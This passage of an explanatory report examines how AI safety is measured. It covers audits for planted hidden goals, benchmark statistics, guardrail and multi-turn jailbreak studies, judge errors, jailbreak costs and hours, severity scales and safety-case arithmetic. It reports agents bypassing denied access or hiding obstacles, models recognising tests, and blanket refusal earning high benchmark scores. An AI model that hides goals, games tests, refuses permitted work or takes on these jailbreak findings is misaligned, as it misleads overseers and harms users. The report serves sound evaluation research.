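Nanda also pointed out that a researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one. But if the researcher's methods find most planted goals, a search that finds nothing should still lower their estimate of the risk.

The previous section showed how such an estimate falls as the detection rate rises. The rate has to apply to the model being audited, and she can't tell from the audit what that rate is. Suppose she again starts from a 10 per cent chance of a hidden goal, finds nothing, and would have dismissed any false lead. If the model resembles the easiest ones in the benchmark and she used the best tool, which found 86.6 per cent of the goals there, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If it resembles the hardest, where the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, the chance falls only to 8 per cent.

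Repeating an audit with the same method mostly finds the same behaviours again, so changing the method is more useful. The auditor found some planted behaviours almost every time and others almost never. As a result, 16 searches by chat alone would find fewer than the 99.9 per cent expected if each search had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success.

The number of planted behaviours also limits what anyone can conclude. Even if a future tool found all 14 on every attempt, and the 14 were a random sample of the goals developers should worry about, the tool could still miss up to 19 per cent of such goals, at 95 per cent confidence. Running thousands of searches on the same 14 behaviours doesn't improve that figure. The 14 are also not a random sample, because researchers chose behaviours they could think of and knew how to plant.

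Some researchers have suggested that if they understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid searching it by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Their explanation would have to be complete enough to run in place of the model and contain nothing harmful that its readers had misunderstood. None of the methods in the previous section comes close to explaining that much of a model.

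## What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests for known problems that a developer can rerun on every new model, whereas an alignment audit looks for problems nobody has written down yet. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

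A developer scores a system by sending it each prompt in the set. A judge, often another language model, marks each answer as a pass or a fail according to written criteria, and the score is the share of answers that pass. A benchmark for our toxin filter might contain 1,000 requests for steps to produce a toxin. If the judge decides that 985 of the answers gave no usable help, the score is 98.5 per cent.

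Choices in every part of this procedure affect the score. The system tested might be the model alone or the model with its filters. The criteria might fail any answer that names an ingredient, or only answers that someone could follow. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged.

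Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Röttger and colleagues of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. Developers who published safety scores mostly used different tests, so customers couldn't compare them. *HELM Safety* ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks to make comparison possible.

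### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose the system passes all 1,000 tests. Its failure rate could still be above zero. As the first section showed, n independent tests without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

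If a system passes all 1,000 tests in a benchmark, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, which still allows 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. For n tests, the limit rises from about 3/n with no failures to 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

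The bound applies only to requests similar to the test prompts, and ordinary traffic differs from them. The service described earlier handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which only 100 are harmful. If those 100 resembled the test prompts, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about one failure every three days. But people who want a toxin choose their own wording. If researchers wrote the test prompts, the bound strictly covers only requests those researchers might have written.

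The tests must also be independent. Benchmark builders often produce many prompts by rewording a few. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and the system treats all 20 wordings alike, the developer has in effect run only 50 tests, and the limit is about 6 per cent.

A developer can make the test more realistic by sampling from actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. When a conversation involves software tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and the model under test may detect inconsistencies. The sample also contains few rare cases, which is a problem if the developer is worried about requests involving toxins.

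### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from published datasets, but 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, at 85.3 per cent, but classified only 33.8 per cent of the new prompts correctly.

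The model scored 91.0 per cent on the 1,300 public prompts and 33.8 per cent on the other 145 (49 correct answers), which Young describes as a gap of 57.2 percentage points. The overall score of 85.3 per cent averages both groups, so subtracting 33.8 from it would give a smaller gap of 51.5 points. The lower score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap.

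The two groups of prompts also differ in that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are ordinary conversations, whereas only 10 of the new ones are harmless. A lenient guardrail gets harmless prompts right just by letting them through. The last two columns of this table, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this difference. Their ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless prompts.

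| Guardrail | Public prompts correct | New prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it caught about a fifth of them in both groups. Young's conclusion that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

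One explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test items or close copies of them. Suppose a guardrail classifies 60 per cent of unfamiliar prompts correctly, and half of a benchmark's prompts were in its training data with the right labels. If it remembers those labels perfectly, it scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 per cent. A guardrail that classifies 80 per cent of unfamiliar prompts correctly would get the same score, so nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone.

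Young says contamination can't be proven here. A simpler explanation is that the new prompts may just be harder. The public prompts are mostly outright requests for something harmful, while the new ones are set in a plausible professional context that obscures their purpose. Some of the new prompts may also have debatable labels. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which many policies would allow. A researcher could test for contamination by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard's score fell on those too, memorisation would be a more likely cause.

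A developer needs to know a guardrail's miss rate and false positive rate on new prompts, and measuring the false positive rate requires many more than 10 harmless prompts. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores fall on new prompts, but a guardrail that decided by coin toss would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which had the smallest drop, was right on 55.5 per cent of the whole test. Accuracy on the new prompts can also mislead, because a guardrail that flagged everything would score 93 per cent on them.

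The study also found that two of the guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that a pass rate may not show. One did this in 13.6 per cent of responses and the other in 11.1 per cent. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guardrail was supposed to block.

### One message or several

Many benchmarks send one prompt and judge one answer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared this kind of test with conversations in which the attacker could respond to each refusal. They tested 15 closed models (which customers can use but not download) from five companies, using 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

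Attacks using a single prompt succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.89 and 88.30 per cent of the time. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Successful single prompts | Successful attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
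| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally resistant to single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-prompt ones. Nova 2 Lite had one of the weaker single-prompt results but the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. A single-prompt score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model resists attacks in a conversation.

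The two tests used different attacks, so a difference between a model's two scores doesn't necessarily mean that conversations are more dangerous in themselves. The difference combines the effect of extra turns with the effect of different material, which may be why the Nova models' results reversed. To isolate the effect of extra turns, a tester would have to start both tests with the same requests and let the attacker continue in only one.

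Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies put around them, so an 11 per cent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 means that about one in nine of Cisco's attacks worked on the model alone. Cisco also chose some prompts because they had worked well before, and the topics include profanity and specialised advice as well as violence. For these reasons, the scores also don't measure how often products fail.

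Small differences in the second column mean little. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks in the same conversation are not independent. If we count conversations instead of attacks, the margin of error around Claude Opus 4.5's result is about 6 points, so it and Nova 2 Lite could be equally resistant. The gap between the two Grok rows is much too large to be explained by sampling error. Both rows are for the same model with one setting changed, so a published score may not apply to a customer who uses a different setting.

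Cisco found a similar effect in an earlier study of eight openly released models, where attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Cisco also reported that the models with the widest gaps between the two success rates tended to come from companies that talk more about capability than safety. This pattern could easily be a coincidence, since each study covered only a handful of companies.

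### Answers that the judge gets wrong

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures how much a model's safety score drops under attack. Its AILuminate safety benchmark measures how often models give acceptable answers to hazardous prompts, and its jailbreak benchmark applies attacks and grades the answers by the same rules. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the "Resilience Gap". If 80 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable normally and 60 per cent under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points.

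MLCommons' draft benchmark, version 0.5, tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Under attack, the average safety score fell by 19.81 per cent, which should mean percentage points, given how MLCommons defines the drop. Thirty-five models got a lower grade. MLCommons also says that no model matched its ordinary safety rating, so the other four presumably lost points without dropping a whole grade. Five models that also accept images lost 25.27 per cent on average. All the tests were single prompts in English. MLCommons did not name the models, so the results can help readers judge the field but not choose a product.

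A language model judged the answers, and MLCommons published its error rates, which benchmark builders should do more often. It had a "false safe" rate of 17.1 per cent and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7 per cent. If these are the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the judge got wrong, and if v is the true share of harmful answers, then

measured share of harmful answers = 0.829 × v + 0.297 × (1 − v)

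The judge's errors shrink every difference in the rate of harmful answers to about 53 per cent of its true size. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one 29.7 per cent of the time, and a model that gave one 20 per cent of the time would score 40.3 per cent, so a true difference of 20 points would look like 10.6. A measured drop of 19.81 points would correspond to a true drop of about 37.

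That correction is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both tests. Attacks often produce disguised or oddly formatted answers, which may be harder to judge, so part of the measured gap could come from the judge's mistakes. MLCommons says the error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

Model judges also make mistakes in consistent directions. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard's account of Anthropic's advice, judges may miss harmful details, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own company. A judge might pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though production steps follow. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce these errors. A developer can estimate them by having experts label a random sample of the same answers, and then correct the score with the formula above.

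### Refusals that earn a good score

The easiest way for a model to do well on a benchmark of harmful requests is to refuse everything. That model would also refuse a nurse's question about poisoning, but the benchmark doesn't include such questions, so the refusal doesn't lower its score.

Refusing to answer can itself do harm. In Anthropic's example, a model that declined every conversation about suicide could get a perfect refusal score while leaving a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. A better benchmark would describe what a good answer contains and grade answers against it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises applicants for research grants to count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as failures.

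Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index covering a limited set of harms. It gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, then combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to refusals. The formula used to combine them can hide differences between models. If refusals counted for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, the same as one that refused 67 per cent of harmful requests and answered 67 per cent of harmless ones. Publishing the two rates separately avoids this problem.

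The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out dual-use requests, where filters make many of their mistakes. A model could do very well on the index and still block a toxicologist's ordinary work.

The index also measures different things for different companies. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but it runs openly released models on its own computers without safety classifiers. The results fairly reflect what someone determined to misuse each model would face, but they don't show which model was better trained to refuse.

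### Scores that rise with general ability

If models keep getting better at a safety benchmark, they may be getting safer, or they may just be getting more capable. In a 2024 study summarised by Conley and Chang, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both, including scores for truthfulness and for resistance to fixed sets of attacks. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a rise as progress on safety.

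A truthfulness benchmark consists of factual questions, and a model with more factual knowledge will answer more of them correctly, whether or not it has become less prone to deceive. Users may still benefit from getting fewer false answers. But the higher score gives no reason to think that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, or that the improvement would help with a problem unrelated to knowledge.

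Ren and colleagues found that capability was much more weakly linked to bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. Cisco's results are consistent with the weak link between capability and resistance to attacks. Attacks over several turns succeeded on 24.68 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.4, but on only about 12 per cent against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. They also succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20 per cent) than against the older Opus 4.5 (11.16 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. These are a few comparisons between related models, from a report that didn't measure capability, so they don't test the 2024 claim. But they suggest buyers shouldn't assume a company's most capable model is its most resistant to attack.

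A developer can check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability by plotting many models' scores on it against their general capability scores. If the capability scores nearly determine the safety scores, the benchmark adds little information. A model's distance above or below the trend is more useful than its raw safety score.

### Anthropic's advice to evaluators

In recommendations published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities. This covers requests that are meant to be harmless but carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

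The company advises developers to decide what they want to measure before testing, and to involve subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, who know what realistic risks and good answers look like. It also distinguishes observing how a model behaves from testing whether a particular change caused the behaviour. A better score for a new model, for example, doesn't show that its new safety training worked, because other things about the model also changed. To test that, the developer would have to train the model with and without the new safety data and compare the two.

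Anthropic also recommends that developers use fresh and varied prompts, measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, check model judges against human judges, report statistical uncertainty, and record the test settings so that others can repeat the work. It wants tests of whole conversations too, with a second model playing the user and responding to the first model's answers. One of its examples is a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question could pass as innocent, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

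In these simulations, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is sensible because one set of production steps is enough to do harm, but it makes scores depend on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each turn will fail about 5 per cent of five-turn conversations and 18 per cent of twenty-turn ones. Scores are therefore comparable only when the conversations are of similar length.

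Anthropic's advice is good, and most of it would be familiar to anyone who designs experiments. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Better reporting would help readers answer both questions. But a company that follows all of the advice still chooses its own prompts, and careful statistics can't show that those prompts resemble the requests that will later cause harm.

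Running the tests can also be dangerous. Developers sometimes switch off a model's usual safeguards to see how it behaves, and a capable model may affect systems outside the test environment. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access.

### Comparing versions and catching regressions

A fixed set of prompts is very good for comparing two versions of the same system, but poor for estimating how often a system will fail in use. Suppose the old version of an assistant fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails 35. Because both versions answered the same prompts, the developer can assess this 1.5-point difference by looking only at the prompts where the results differ. If both versions failed the same 15 prompts, the new version fixed 5 failures and introduced 20. If neither version were better, a split at least that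 uneven would happen only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The developer can also read the 20 new failures and look for what they have in common.

When OpenAI finds a problem in a model, it often builds a test for it and runs the same test on later models to see whether the problem returns. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models check, for example, whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial of access or hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task.

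A benchmark can also rank models correctly when its absolute scores are wrong. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a test will grade them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Most people would expect the opposite from a model that recognises tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. This finding comes from OpenAI's summary of its own study and concerns one kind of behaviour, but it supports using such scores to choose between models.

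Breaking a score down by topic can show a developer what to improve. In Cisco's single-prompt tests, attacks succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice, and a few techniques accounted for much of the weakness. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models were much better at responding to people in obvious crisis, but some still had trouble with creative writing and role-play about suicide. An average over all the conversations would have shown the improvement but not these remaining problems.

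Prompts have to stay the same for results to be comparable, but reusing them risks contamination. A developer can keep one private set fixed for comparisons and write another for each release. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to avoid contamination. OpenAI has AI agents vary tasks and search for new failures, then turns confirmed failures into fixed tests. Once developers have trained a model to avoid those failures, passing the tests shows that the training worked on those cases, but it shows much less about failures the agents haven't found.

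## What adversarial testing can establish

A benchmark estimates how often a system fails on prompts like the ones it contains, but an attacker looks for the prompts on which it fails. Suppose a toxin filter misses every request containing a certain unusual phrase, which appears in one in a million harmful requests. A developer who tests 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests has a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If none fail, the developer can report with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1 per cent. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every request, and the filter will miss them all.

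The developer's bound is correct, but it doesn't cover requests that someone chooses after seeing how the filter responded to earlier ones. A much bigger random sample would help a little. With 3 million requests, the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the phrase at least once, but other phrases may be rarer still.

Almost any large system fails on some input, so it is more useful to ask how much time, skill or money an attacker needs to find such an input. A filter that takes an expert 400 hours to get past will stop more people than one that takes ten minutes.

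Developers can estimate this effort even from a test in which nobody succeeds. In the first section's example, twenty testers spent a total of 800 hours on the filter, forty hours each, without success. If successes come at a constant rate per hour, the 3/n bound limits that rate to 3 per 800 hours, so a success takes at least 267 hours on average. But the rate may rise as testers learn, and the estimate doesn't cover people with better methods than these testers had.

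The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the testers can adapt. In a fixed test, they write all the attacks beforehand and run the same ones on every system. In an adaptive test, they change each attempt based on how the last one went. Fixed tests take less work and make comparisons fairer, but published defences that did well on fixed attacks have often failed under adaptive testing.

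### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares companies' safeguards using fixed attacks. The researchers started from 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

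The researchers tried each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers tried those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that domain. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the 72.

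| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert had not tailored them to either model. The expert's combinations succeeded most in the same domains as the random ones, so random search seems to be a good way to find where a weak model is weakest.

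The two low costs are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and for an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests before testing it fully. By this method, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Gemini therefore failed for under $300 only by the simpler method.

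FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, as it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, either at random or with the expert's help.

Even that absence may partly be due to the automated judge. People who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it had missed 24 per cent of successful answers overall and 33 per cent in biology. If it missed biology successes at the same rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the cut-off. The rate probably varies, because the same judge passed ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the leaderboard's counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but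 not whether they were correct.

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. The researchers also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimal standard that no known or easily found attack of this kind should reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyber attacks. If a model fails, its developer has left out protections that competitors already use. A model that passes has resisted these attacks, but Timm and colleagues say this doesn't make it secure.

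The leaderboard's creators left out adaptive attacks because of the cost of running a separate search against each model. They also say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard is good evidence that these two are harder to break than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can't rank them against each other or show how long either would withstand an attacker who adapts.

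### A cost estimate from no successes

The researchers had no successes with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate a cost per success and used the 3/n bound instead. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, at most 0.3 per cent of all combinations are, with 95 per cent confidence. Someone trying combinations at random would therefore need at least 333 attempts on average to find a universal one.

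The cost of testing each combination depends on how sure the attacker wants to be that it works. Timm and colleagues allow 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent with reasonable reliability. At an assumed price of 40 cents per request, the total is

333 combinations × 103 requests × $0.40 ≈ $13,700

which is close to the published $14,200.

This is a limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3 per cent of combinations worked, trying 100 of them would cost about $4,100 and give an attacker a 26 per cent chance of finding one that worked.

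The exact figure is also somewhat doubtful. The report gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, although the models' prices differ. The figure is also the same whether the attacker tests every combination fully or discards the weak ones early. Discarding them early reduced the report's other estimates by a factor of roughly five to eleven, so it should have lowered this one too.

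More fundamentally, the calculation covers only random search through this set of combinations. If none of the 100 million combinations works, an attacker could spend any amount searching them and find nothing, while someone using a different method might succeed for $50.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long expert red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the newer one for requests about biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

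The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models and one type of request, so it shows how much safeguards can improve, not how much they usually do. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The speaker adds that some kinds of request get through much more easily than others because companies have concentrated on preventing a few kinds of misuse.

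AISI's results in 2026 were similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. Some took only hours, but the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning more information or access than an ordinary user has.

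FAR.AI tested both models and found no universal jailbreaks in either. This doesn't contradict AISI's results. AISI's testers had privileged access and looked for attacks suited to the specific system, and OpenAI may have fixed what they found before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 the week after launch. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily overestimate how hard GPT-5.6 is to break.

The amount of effort a developer puts into testing isn't a reliable guide either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks within hours.

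The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak means little unless we know who was looking. A novice might need many times as long as AISI's experts, or give up. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others may need only minutes. Repeated attempts also matter. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026.

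### Two scales for severity

A central question in the dispute over Fable 5's suspension is how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. One that takes six hours to find may help a great deal or hardly at all. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The industry's Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its scale before then.

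| What the scale rates | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest score (4) for expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | Highest score (3) if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the jailbreak works on only one vulnerability | 0 if it works for one action or target, 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
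| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person keeps it secret, highest if it is public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
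| Overall rating | Five levels, from informational to critical | Low to critical |

Both scales add up the four scores and give capability gain special importance. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it.

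For the highest capability gain, Anthropic compares the output with what experts can do, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a mediocre model might therefore fit the Forum's description of a 3. It would also fit the description of a 0, because attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests that it would give a 0, but the final version should make this explicit.

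Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. If a jailbreak produced the same output today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

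A severity rating therefore needs a date. It can fall because other tools catch up, even if no one fixes the jailbreak. It can also rise, for instance when someone publishes a jailbreak that had been secret.

This way of rating jailbreaks compares them with alternative tools, which, according to Tom's Hardware, include other language models with fewer safeguards. If Grok 4.5 gave the same help for $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model would add little capability and get a low rating. That rating would fairly describe what one more jailbreak adds, but if every company relied on such ratings, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own. FAR.AI concludes instead that every developer should meet the same minimum standard, because attackers will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

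### From red-teaming to a safety case

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to turn results like these into an estimate of harm. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, introduced in the first section, shows how this could work for an imaginary assistant. The developer in their example measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, estimates how many would-be attackers this effort would deter, and keeps updating the estimate after release. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

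Suppose 100 novices a year consider making a toxin. An attempt takes 500 hours without an assistant and 200 with an assistant that has no safeguards. Experts estimate how many of the 100 would persist for a given number of hours, and one in ten of those who persist succeeds.

| Assistant | Hours needed | People who persist | Successful attacks a year | Attacks added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
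| None | 500 | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| No safeguards | 200 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Safeguards that take 50 hours to bypass | 250 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Safeguards that take 250 hours to bypass | 450 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Red-teaming provides an estimate of how long it takes to bypass the safeguards. The twenty testers who spent 800 hours without success would support the 250-hour estimate if real attackers were no better than the testers. With safeguards that strong, 12 of the 14 people who would have used the unprotected assistant would give up. If the bypass took only six hours, as it did for AISI's experts with GPT-5.5, it would raise the total from 200 to 206 hours and deter almost nobody. Novices would probably take longer than AISI's experts, but the example shows why even a 40-fold increase in bypass time, from minutes to hours, may not be enough by itself.

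The table assumes that every attacker has to find a way past the safeguards. Suppose instead that four times a year somebody publishes a jailbreak that removes the 250-hour obstacle until the developer fixes it. If u is the share of the year during which such a jailbreak works, then

attacks added per year = 1.3 × u + 0.1 × (1 − u)

The result is 0.11 added attacks a year if each fix takes a day, 0.19 if it takes a week, and 0.49 if it takes 30 days. A developer willing to accept at most 0.15 would have to fix each jailbreak in less than four days on average, however well the safeguards had done in testing before release.

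The formula's simplifications could make the estimate too high or too low. A jailbreak that works for one day is of little use to someone who needs help for months, but someone who can collect all the answers in an afternoon keeps them after the fix.

The developer also has to know about a jailbreak to fix it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix jailbreaks they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Attackers who find their own jailbreaks have good reason to keep them secret, and could go on using them for months. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and that it continues automated searches after release. Retesting matters because an update may not fix the problem, and AISI was unable to confirm that the GPT-5.5 update did.

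### The weakest inputs

The least certain input is how many people would persist. If four people rather than two would keep going for 450 hours, the well-protected assistant adds 0.3 attacks a year instead of 0.1. Experts can't reliably estimate whether the number is two or four, because hardly anyone attempts this and those who do rarely report their hours. Reporting the result as a range would at least show how much it depends on guesswork.

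The time needed to bypass the safeguards is easier to measure, but it may differ between testers and attackers. Paid testers stop when their contract ends. Attackers can also share what they find, so the relevant time may be how long the fastest person who publishes a method takes, rather than the average novice. In the example, an error in this time matters about as much as an error in persistence. If bypassing the safeguards actually took 50 hours instead of 250, the added risk would be seven times as high.

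Modelling only novices also leaves out attackers who already have training, money or government backing. A group with enough money for a laboratory can also afford $14,200. These attackers may need the assistant less, but a little help could matter more because they are more likely to succeed. The developer needs a separate estimate for them, based on tests by people with greater skill.

Even a good estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. The limit of 0.15 attacks a year in the example was a choice. A government could reasonably choose a different limit for a toxin that might kill three people than for a disease that might kill millions. When the developer sets the limit, it also decides for people who never agreed to take the risk.

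## Mathematical limits and proofs

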